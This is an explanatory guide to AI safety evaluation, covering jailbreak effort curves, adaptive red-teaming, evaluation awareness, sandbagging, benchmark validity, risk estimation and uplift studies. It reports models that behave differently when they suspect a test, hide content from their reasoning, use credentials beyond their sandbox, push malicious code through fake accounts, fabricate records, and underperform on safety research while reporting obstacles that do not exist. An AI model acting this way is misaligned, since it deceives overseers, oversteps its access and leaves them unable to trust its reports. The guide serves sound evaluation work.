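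The Network calls tuning and reporting results on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting test items into three separate sets: 2 to 5 items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result, used only once. The phishing team could split its 200 prompts into 4, 146 and 50. Rewordings of one basic request should all go into the same set, so that the team doesn't tune on near-copies of its final prompts.

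This split is a drawback when failures are rare, because it leaves fewer prompts for the final test. If the model has no failures on 50 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%, compared with 1.5% for no failures on all 200. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The phishing team would do better to write several hundred new prompts for the final test and tune on the ones it has.

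The Network sets no rule for when to stop tuning. One reasonable approach is to fix a budget in advance that matches the threat model, and to stop earlier only if several rounds in a row bring no improvement beyond chance. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the team should report this, because the model can probably do more.

Whether overfitting to the test prompts is a mistake also depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A fraudster only needs a wording that works on one request. When attackers can practise on the exact request they want answered, attack results tuned on the test prompts may estimate their success more realistically than results on new prompts.

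### Failure rate against effort

An attack's success depends so much on effort that a single success rate is hard to interpret. fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports attack success rates from a Gray Swan comparison, ranging from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model, but not the number of attempts or the attacker's resources. Readers can see which model did better, but not how the 2.3% would change if the attacker tried ten times as hard. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, at least gives the number of attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against the new model and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

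It is better to report a curve F(b), the share of goals that the attacker achieves with a budget of b or less. The budget can be a number of attempts, as in the any-of-K rates above, hours of expert work, or money. The tester varies one of these and states the others, along with the attacker's skill and knowledge of the defences.

Measuring the effort needed to get around a model's safeguards can reveal progress that a yes-or-no result would hide. AISI's red teamers have found a way around the safeguards of every system they have tested. But *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That would put off a casual criminal, though it is still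 not much time for a determined one.

Calculations of the time to success have to include unsuccessful attempts. Suppose the phishing company gives five red teamers 20 hours each, and three of them succeed, after 2, 6 and 10 hours. The average of the successful times is 6 hours, but that leaves out the two people who needed more than 20. The median over all five is 10 hours, and 60% succeeded within the budget. If ten red teamers had all failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed within 20 hours would still be about 26%, and that bound would not apply to longer attempts.

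### Testers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks gets easier to defend against over time, even if nobody cheats. The developer can train a filter until it blocks every published attack, but the filter may still miss new ones. Real attackers see which attempts fail and change their approach, so anyone testing defences has to be able to do the same. In the Gray Swan tests of Anthropic's models, using a stronger attacker reversed the ranking.

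OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar approach to finding misbehaviour that nobody asked the model for. Auditor agents, which are AI models with a large computing budget, change the tasks and the environment, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for comparing models.

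### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Researchers can look for it in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or ask the model directly. Developers can also look for signs of it in the model's internal activity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models tend to distinguish tests from real use, and whether they are able to. A model may be able to do so when asked but rarely do so unprompted.

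In 96% of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Transcripts in which the model recognized the test but did nothing about it score lower. For earlier models, the share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

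Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, in a statement covered by Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It expects the problem to grow, according to denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*.

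A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested is an imperfect sign of its awareness. The Network warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. AISI has also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A model may also mention tests more often without being more aware of them. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than its predecessor, but according to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

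### What a figure like 96% means for a test result

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is, and it might have the same thought while working for a real customer. To know how well a model tells tests from real use, one needs to know how often it mentions being tested in each. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the rates OpenAI published for six of its models, which mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of comparable real ones. These models often recognized the test, and some also mistook real work for a test fairly often.

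Awareness of being tested distorts a result only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the phishing assistant fails in 40 of its 2,000 responses and mentions a possible test in 96% of them, leaving 80 in which it doesn't. If the failures are spread evenly, the failure rate is 2% in both groups, and awareness seems to make no difference. If all 40 are among the 80, the rate is 50% when the assistant mentions no test, and the overall 2% is badly misleading. The 96% figure can't distinguish these cases, so the team should publish the failures separately for each group.

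Even that comparison can mislead, because crude requests probably attract both more suspicion and more refusals. The team could instead send each request in two versions, one with an obvious sign of a test, such as an invented bank, and compare the failure rates.

The evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated with misuse and deceived people slightly but consistently more, according to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*. This suggests that ordinary tests made the model look slightly safer than it is, although the suppression may have other effects.

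OpenAI found the opposite in a test of whether its models respect warnings. All six models scored lower in the test than in comparable real sessions with Codex, its programming tool, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have affected the results. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it passed 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it passed only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. This explanation is less certain than the difference between test and real sessions, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and the models' guesses were not randomly assigned.

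Anthropic has also produced a model that behaves worse when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help a normal user with a terrorist plot, but a prompt saying it would be graded, together with a clearly visible grader, could get it to comply.

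It is therefore often unclear why a newer model does better on a test. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's other figures suggest that awareness isn't the only reason. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores in the audit, 36% and 35%. But when Anthropic put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. However, the models' awareness may have differed more in the sandbox than in the audit.

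Bad behaviour in a test still counts even if the model has written that nothing in it is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

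### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to check a test is to compare its results with records of real use. In OpenAI's study, the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them. But the gap between test and real use varied from 10 to 37 points, so no fixed correction would turn a test score into a real-world rate. The comparison also requires a developer willing to share its records and enough real cases, which are lacking when failures are rare.

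The other main remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates the responses of any tools. This removes many artificial cues, but mistakes in the simulated responses can still reveal that the model is being tested. OpenAI gives no figure in its post for how much this method reduces models' awareness of being tested, and it warns that a setting that fooled one generation of models may not work on the next. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that evaluators should measure how well a model can notice tests and evade detection, and place less trust in good results from models that are better at both.

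### When a model holds back

A model can also perform below its ability without refusing. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), AISI had so far found that some models could strategically underperform when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

OpenAI has since found a less clear-cut case. While working on safety research, GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist, and in most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to the company's report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6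 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of strategy, and that the model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly.

Whatever the reason, an evaluator who used only the first description would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. Evaluators can detect such underestimates with little effort, and without access to the model's internals, by describing the same task in several ways.

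### What outside evaluators need

Many of these checks depend on the developer's cooperation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an evaluator's access to the model, to information about it and to time.

With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. This can be enough for a good test of ability if the developer also provides a version without refusals or filters. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities of individual tokens. White-box access includes all internal activity and the ability to train the model further. Evaluators need this level of access to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect. An evaluator with only the public product is in the weakest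 position, because safeguards hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep the sample too small.

Information such as which tests the developer has already run helps evaluators find blind spots. With more time, they can fix a broken test and run it again. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the 20 business days that the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator with wider access could leak company secrets or misuse a model that doesn't refuse requests. They think temporary accounts, activity logs and restricted interfaces can reduce most of these risks.

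OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and training data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

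Evaluators also need to know whether they are testing the version that the public will get. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Using that version to estimate the most the released model can do would err on the side of caution. But a refusal rate measured on an early version could be too high or too low, so the phishing team would have to repeat its test on the version that customers use.

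## Linking test scores to harm in real use

Even a well-run test on the released version gives the phishing team only a failure rate, in this case 2%. The company wants to know how much fraud the assistant will contribute to. To estimate that, the team first needs evidence that the score reflects the property it cares about. It then needs to know how often people ask for help with phishing and how much damage a failure does.

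### Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they cannot measure a trait such as openness to experience directly. Instead, they look at how a test score relates to other scores and to events outside the test.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If 20 assistants take the phishing test and another team's phishing test, roughly the same ones should do well on both. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't merely track something else. If the assistants' phishing ranking matched their ranking on knowledge of history just as closely, the test might be measuring their general ability.

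Predictive evidence shows that the test score forecasts outcomes in real use. Versions of the assistant with lower failure rates should turn up in fewer confirmed fraud cases. This kind of evidence is the most useful for a release decision, but OpenAI's comparison of test results with real coding sessions, described above, is one of the few examples. The company in the phishing example could rank its past versions by test score and by fraud cases per million requests. With three versions, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and with five versions, one time in 120. But the number of known cases also depends on how many fraudsters use the assistant and how hard the company looks for fraud.

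### Safety scores that track capability

A lack of discriminant evidence became a prominent criticism of safety benchmarks in 2024. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which 26 chat models differed most in their scores on 12 capability benchmarks. This direction accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

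| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

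For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise, and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a larger model would not have improved that score.

The scoring formula can matter as much as the topic being tested. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20.

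These correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, an estimate of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.64, so it doesn't establish that Discrim-Eval is independent of capability. A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability, because developers with the most money may spend more on both capability and safety training. Random scores would also correlate weakly with capability, so, as Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

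Later work on AI agents suggests a weaker relationship. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and scores on a misalignment measure among 21 models. The correlation was 0.07 among 19 newer models and −0.16 across all 40. The researchers had predicted a pooled value between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that would exclude the earlier −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44, so the relationship may not have changed.

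The more convincing evidence in that study comes from comparing developers. Models with similar capability scores had different safety scores depending on the developer, and these differences persisted after the researchers adjusted for capability. This would be expected if the tests measured something about how each developer trains its models. A test can also be too easy to be informative. On one set of jailbreak requests in the study, 11 of 22 models refused everything, so their scores were identical and could not be used to rank them.

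Capability may make some failures more likely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also reports that, on several benchmarks, some agents took actions they had recognized as unsafe. This fits a distinction that Ren and colleagues tentatively drew between knowing what is right, which improves with capability, and being inclined to do it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together.

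### Separating size from ability

If a dozen test scores rise and fall together, they may reflect one underlying ability or several. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis goes wrong on language models because size affects almost everything they do. The main factor it finds may be little more than the number of parameters.

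Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

x = Lf + e, with f = w ln(n) + r

Here x is the list of a model's test scores and f is the shorter list of its hidden capabilities. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each capability affects each score, and e is the error specific to each test. In the second equation, n is the number of parameters, w measures how much size contributes to each capability, and r is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. Kearns first transforms the scores so that they can follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens out near 100%.

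Kearns used data on 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. The data covered 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. The structured model gave three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These roughly covered simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and problems with many steps.

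In Kearns's thesis, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) as the version with both, so the curve seems to have split up the dominant factor. Kearns concludes instead that including size showed that the dominant factor was an illusion. Including size did improve two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but the version without size fitted the data more closely.

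Kearns also tested how well the structured model predicts scores. It estimated capabilities from 18 subtasks and used them to predict the best 20% of scores on the remaining one. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from language model size alone. Both methods clearly beat the size-only prediction, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of 19 subtasks, which could easily be luck, and about 70% of its average advantage came from a single subtask.

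The thesis includes no safety benchmarks, so it can't show whether safety scores measure safety. But a team could apply the same check to safety tests. If one factor dominates the results, the team should test whether that factor correlates with model size before calling it "safety".

### Why a single safety score misleads

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did look for factors in safety benchmarks. They sent the prompts from eight benchmarks, 5,255 in all, to as many as 192 models and collected one response to each. Item response theory, which they borrowed from educational testing, estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. The chance that a model passes an item is

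P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the model passes half the time. The discrimination, a, says how sharply the chance rises around that point. With a = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time. "Ability" here only means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal.

The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

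- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests. It also covers OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, but in the opposite direction.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and, less obviously, Do-Not-Answer, which is a test of refusal.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, which is good convergent evidence for the first factor. This factor is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but overlaps a good deal with contextual harm (0.65).

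The number of factors is uncertain. Some statistical criteria favoured two rather than three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. The factors also coincide with how the benchmarks score responses. All four benchmarks on the first factor use a language model as judge. The two on the second use other automatic scorers, a classifier and a measure of text similarity, and the two on the third search for fixed phrases. Some of the apparent abilities may therefore reflect errors that one kind of scorer tends to make. Rescoring all the responses with the same scorer would help to settle this.

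A single safety score can be misleading simply because refusing harmful requests conflicts with answering harmless ones. Suppose a score averages three tests of refusal and one of over-refusal. A model refuses 80% of harmful requests on each of the three and answers 90% of the harmless ones, for an average of 82.5. After an update, it refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 55% of harmless ones. Its average rises to 85, although it now refuses almost half of the harmless requests.

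Reversing the over-refusal score before averaging makes the four scores agree better, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a short test could then reproduce the overall ranking more accurately. But the resulting average measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Publishing the separate scores is better because it lets readers decide how much an unnecessary refusal matters to them. If a company needs one number for a decision, it should state the weights and defend them.

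### How often people ask

Engineers usually describe risk as likelihood times severity. A failure rate covers only part of the likelihood, because it gives the chance of a failure *if* somebody makes the request. Yu and colleagues add the missing part by multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in practice:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

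The refusal rates came from AIR 2024 and the prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to a chatbot. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, show how much prevalence matters.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
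| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and for violence are only four points apart, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold.

Prevalence can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within a single category, not when the categories are added up. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of requests on the whole benchmark and Llama 3 8B refused 71%. Over these four categories, however, the paper's figures imply about 2,000 unrefused requests per 100,000 for Opus and 1,370 for Llama, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests, which are common.

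The same assistant can pose different risks in different settings. Suppose it fails on 2% of requests for phishing messages. If one in 1,000 requests to a public app asks for such a message, the assistant will fail about 20 times per million requests. In a company's internal tool, where perhaps one request in 10,000 asks for one, it will fail about twice per million.

Several assumptions in this calculation are doubtful. It treats every response that isn't a clear refusal as a failure, although AIR 2024 has a separate score for ambiguous answers, so the frequencies are probably too high. Benchmark prompts and real requests in the same category may also differ a lot. For example, "sexual content" in WildChat could include romantic fiction that the benchmark would never count as a violation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat isn't a representative sample. Prevalence also isn't fixed,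 since people who want forbidden material will move to whichever model provides it.

Errors in the two factors multiply. If the phishing team knows its failure rate to within a factor of 1.5 and the prevalence only to within a factor of 3, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.2 (assuming the errors are independent). Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the prevalence, so the team would learn more from studying its logs than from running more prompts. A tenfold difference between categories would probably still be clear despite errors of this size, but the 1.5-fold difference between Opus and Llama might not be.

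### How much damage a failure does

Sexual content would be Claude 3 Haiku's biggest problem if only the frequency of failures mattered. But if the average failure on violence and extremism did ten times as much harm as the average failure on sexual content, the two categories would carry about the same risk.

Severity should be measured on a scale where multiplication makes sense, such as money lost or people injured. On a scale from 1 to 5, nobody knows whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. Suppose 36 of the 40 phishing failures are crude templates that cause an average loss of $5 each, and the other 4 are polished messages to named employees that cause an average loss of $500 each. The polished messages account for 92% of the $2,180 total. An update that eliminated every crude template would cut the failure rate by 90% but the expected loss by only about 8%.

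Yu and colleagues work through an example about copyright, for an imaginary platform with 1,000 daily users who each send 10 requests a day. Their estimate multiplies five numbers:

- GPT-4 Turbo fails on about 0.6% of copyright requests that use known jailbreaks.
- About 1% of real requests use a jailbreak.
- About 1 in 500 infringements leads to a lawsuit, judging by 3,944 federal copyright suits a year and roughly 2 million takedown notices.
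- The platform gets 3.65 million requests a year.
- A typical award of damages is $31,591.

Rounded to powers of ten, the product is about $10,000 a year. Without the rounding it is about $13,000.

This estimate is intended as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but two of its steps could be off by more than a factor of ten. One step uses the "typical" award, which is the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which is higher because of a few enormous awards. The published cut-points suggest that the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If they do, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected loss rises to roughly $165,000.

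The lawsuit rate, by contrast, is probably too high. It implies that a platform with only 1,000 daily users would be sued about every two and a half years, and that a service with 100 million would face about 41,000 suits a year, ten times the number of federal copyright suits in the data. Copyright owners send takedown notices about material they find in public, and they never see most private chats.

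The exercise is still useful because readers can see which numbers to question, which they couldn't do from the 0.6% alone. But expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000. For such harms, the team should report the worst plausible outcome separately.

### Human uplift studies

All these calculations start from the model's text, but a phishing message does harm only when someone uses it, and the fraudster may have been able to write it without the model. Human uplift studies address this by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing what they achieve. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise similar, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model.

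Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions. One group works without AI but with ordinary tools such as web search, another works with the model, and the model also does the task alone. The last condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's output. The main result is the uplift ratio,

U = performance with the model / performance without it.

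Suppose the phishing company recruits 260 volunteers and asks each to write a message that would deceive an employee of an invented firm. A panel judges the messages, and nobody sends them. If 26 of the 130 people using web search alone succeed, and 52 of the 130 using the assistant do, U is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.0.

The ratio can mislead when few people succeed unaided. A rise from 1% to 3% gives a higher U than a rise from 40% to 80%, though the second adds twenty times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But if 2% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. Studies should therefore report the two success rates as well as the ratio.

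*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists many ways in which such a study can go wrong. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot. If a quarter of them did so in the phishing study, the control group's expected success rate would rise from 20% to 25%, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6. Participants may share tips across groups, or the provider may update the model halfway through. The volunteers may be students who spend an afternoon on the task, while the company is worried about professional criminals. A model can also make work more fluent without making it more effective, so a panel that rewards good prose would overestimate the uplift.

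Researchers can't ethically test models on the most dangerous tasks, so they have to use harmless substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute only if it predicts performance on similar harmless tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. That is a low threshold, because up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Even when a substitute meets it, nobody can check whether the substitute also predicts performance on the dangerous task.

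Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to demand. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. Kelly and colleagues set a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% with 95% power takes about 130 people per group at the 5% threshold and about 200 at the 0.5% threshold. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that a model is dangerous. But a company claiming that its model adds nothing has to show that even the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect is too small to matter. A small study that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show this.

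These studies are slow and expensive. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, a large one can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time the developer may have released a newer model. They also reviewed existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found inadequate samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. To save time, they propose predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to completed studies. Fitting the regression reliably would require many comparable studies. If its predictions proved accurate, they would also provide the evidence of predictive value that safety benchmarks lack.

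### Harm that depends on context

Roel Dobbe, whom Yu and colleagues cite, argues that multiplying a chain of estimated probabilities may be the wrong approach for AI systems because their failures emerge from interactions between people, institutions and software. Whether a sentence is hate speech depends on who says it to whom, and an assistant asked to write a fake bank email has no information about whether it will be sent to a victim or used in staff training. Groups can also differ in what they judge harmful. In one study that Yu and colleagues describe, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did.

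Yu and colleagues reply that the objection applies equally to nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields know their risk models are incomplete but still use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. They then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because those industries can check their estimates against long records of component failures and accidents. Records that link a language model's responses to actual harm are much rarer.

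A benchmark's failure rate isn't always a lower bound on the risk in use, although Yu and colleagues suggest treating it as one. Reweighting the phishing prompts to match real requests lowered the failure rate from 2% to 1.3%. A rate from deliberately difficult prompts can be too high for ordinary users and too low for a determined attacker.

The objection rules out a claim such as "this assistant is safe". It is much weaker against a claim that states its limits, for example that this version, in the public app, produces a usable phishing message in at most 5% of responses to requests like those tested. The company can use that figure to compare versions, or combine it with its logs to estimate how many such messages the app produces each month. It can't tell from the figure how many people will lose money, because that also depends on spam filters, banks and whether recipients check the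 sender's address.

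## Making the test repeatable

A figure such as "at most 5% of responses" is more useful if someone outside the company can check it. Suppose a bank wants to license the phishing assistant and hires a second team to repeat the test. The bank has to decide what kind of repetition it wants, because a result that holds under one kind may not hold under another.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing differently

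The second team could run the company's code and prompts again. This would show whether the first result was luck, but it would repeat any flaw in the prompts or the judge. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark with 155 cases for AI agents, reports running part of its test three times. The number of successful attacks was the same each time in 16 of the 30 risk categories and varied in the other 14. With about five cases per category, one extra success raises a category's rate by about 20 percentage points. Even where the counts matched, the attacks may have succeeded on different cases in each run.

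Alternatively, the team could write its own code from the company's written description, which also tests whether the description is complete. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, evaluated published attacks for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). It could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers, partly because the models and settings differed.

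The most demanding option is to test the same claim with new prompts and a different judge. If the failure rate is still below 5%, the conclusion no longer depends on one team's choices. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that conclusions about which attack is strongest can fail this kind of check. They ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results in three ways. One attack, which translates requests into less common languages, ranked first under a keyword rule, with a 96.0% success rate, but last, with 2.7%, under a language model judge that also rated how specific and convincing the responses were. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed had merely translated the request back into English.

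Two different tests may disagree because they measure different quantities, so it makes sense to rerun the original code first. The rerun does not have to give exactly 40 failures again. If 40 of the 200 prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, two runs of the same test will usually differ by no more than about 17 failures. A second count of 55 would therefore be consistent with the first, but 70 would suggest that something had changed. With 200 new prompts of the same kind, the difference would usually be no more than about 23.

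### What to record

| Record | Entry for the phishing test |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, and dates of the first and last request |
| Instructions | Full system prompt, and the template that wraps each message |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and random seed, with a note of any that the provider doesn't let users set |
| Tools and safeguards | Web search off, filters on |
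| Test items | All 200 prompts, and how the team chose them |
| Judge | Model version, settings and complete rubric |
| Code | Version number, and the identifier of the exact saved copy |
| Exclusions | Each response left out or requested again, with the reason |
| Transcripts | Every prompt, response and verdict, including those from trial runs |

Testers can't control every setting. GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In the paper's experiment, GPT-5 did the same task three times, and its overall success rate stayed close to 96%. But it produced the same number of valid test cases each time for only 33 of the 43 software requirements.

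Researchers often test models on 40, 50 or 100 prompts from a larger dataset without properly explaining how they chose them, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). If a second team draws its own 50 prompts, it is running a different test.

Excluding responses can change the result too, so the team should calculate the largest effect the exclusions could have. Suppose a server error cuts off 100 of the 2,000 phishing responses, and 40 of the other 1,900 are failures. The failure rate is 2% if all the missing responses would have been acceptable and 7% if all would have been failures. MLCommons did a similar calculation for a model with a problem in one attack, which supplied about one eleventh of its results under attack. If such a model had a failure rate of 30%, dropping that attack could lower the rate by at most 7 percentage points.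 MLCommons concluded that the model's grade would not change.

### How much the implementation matters

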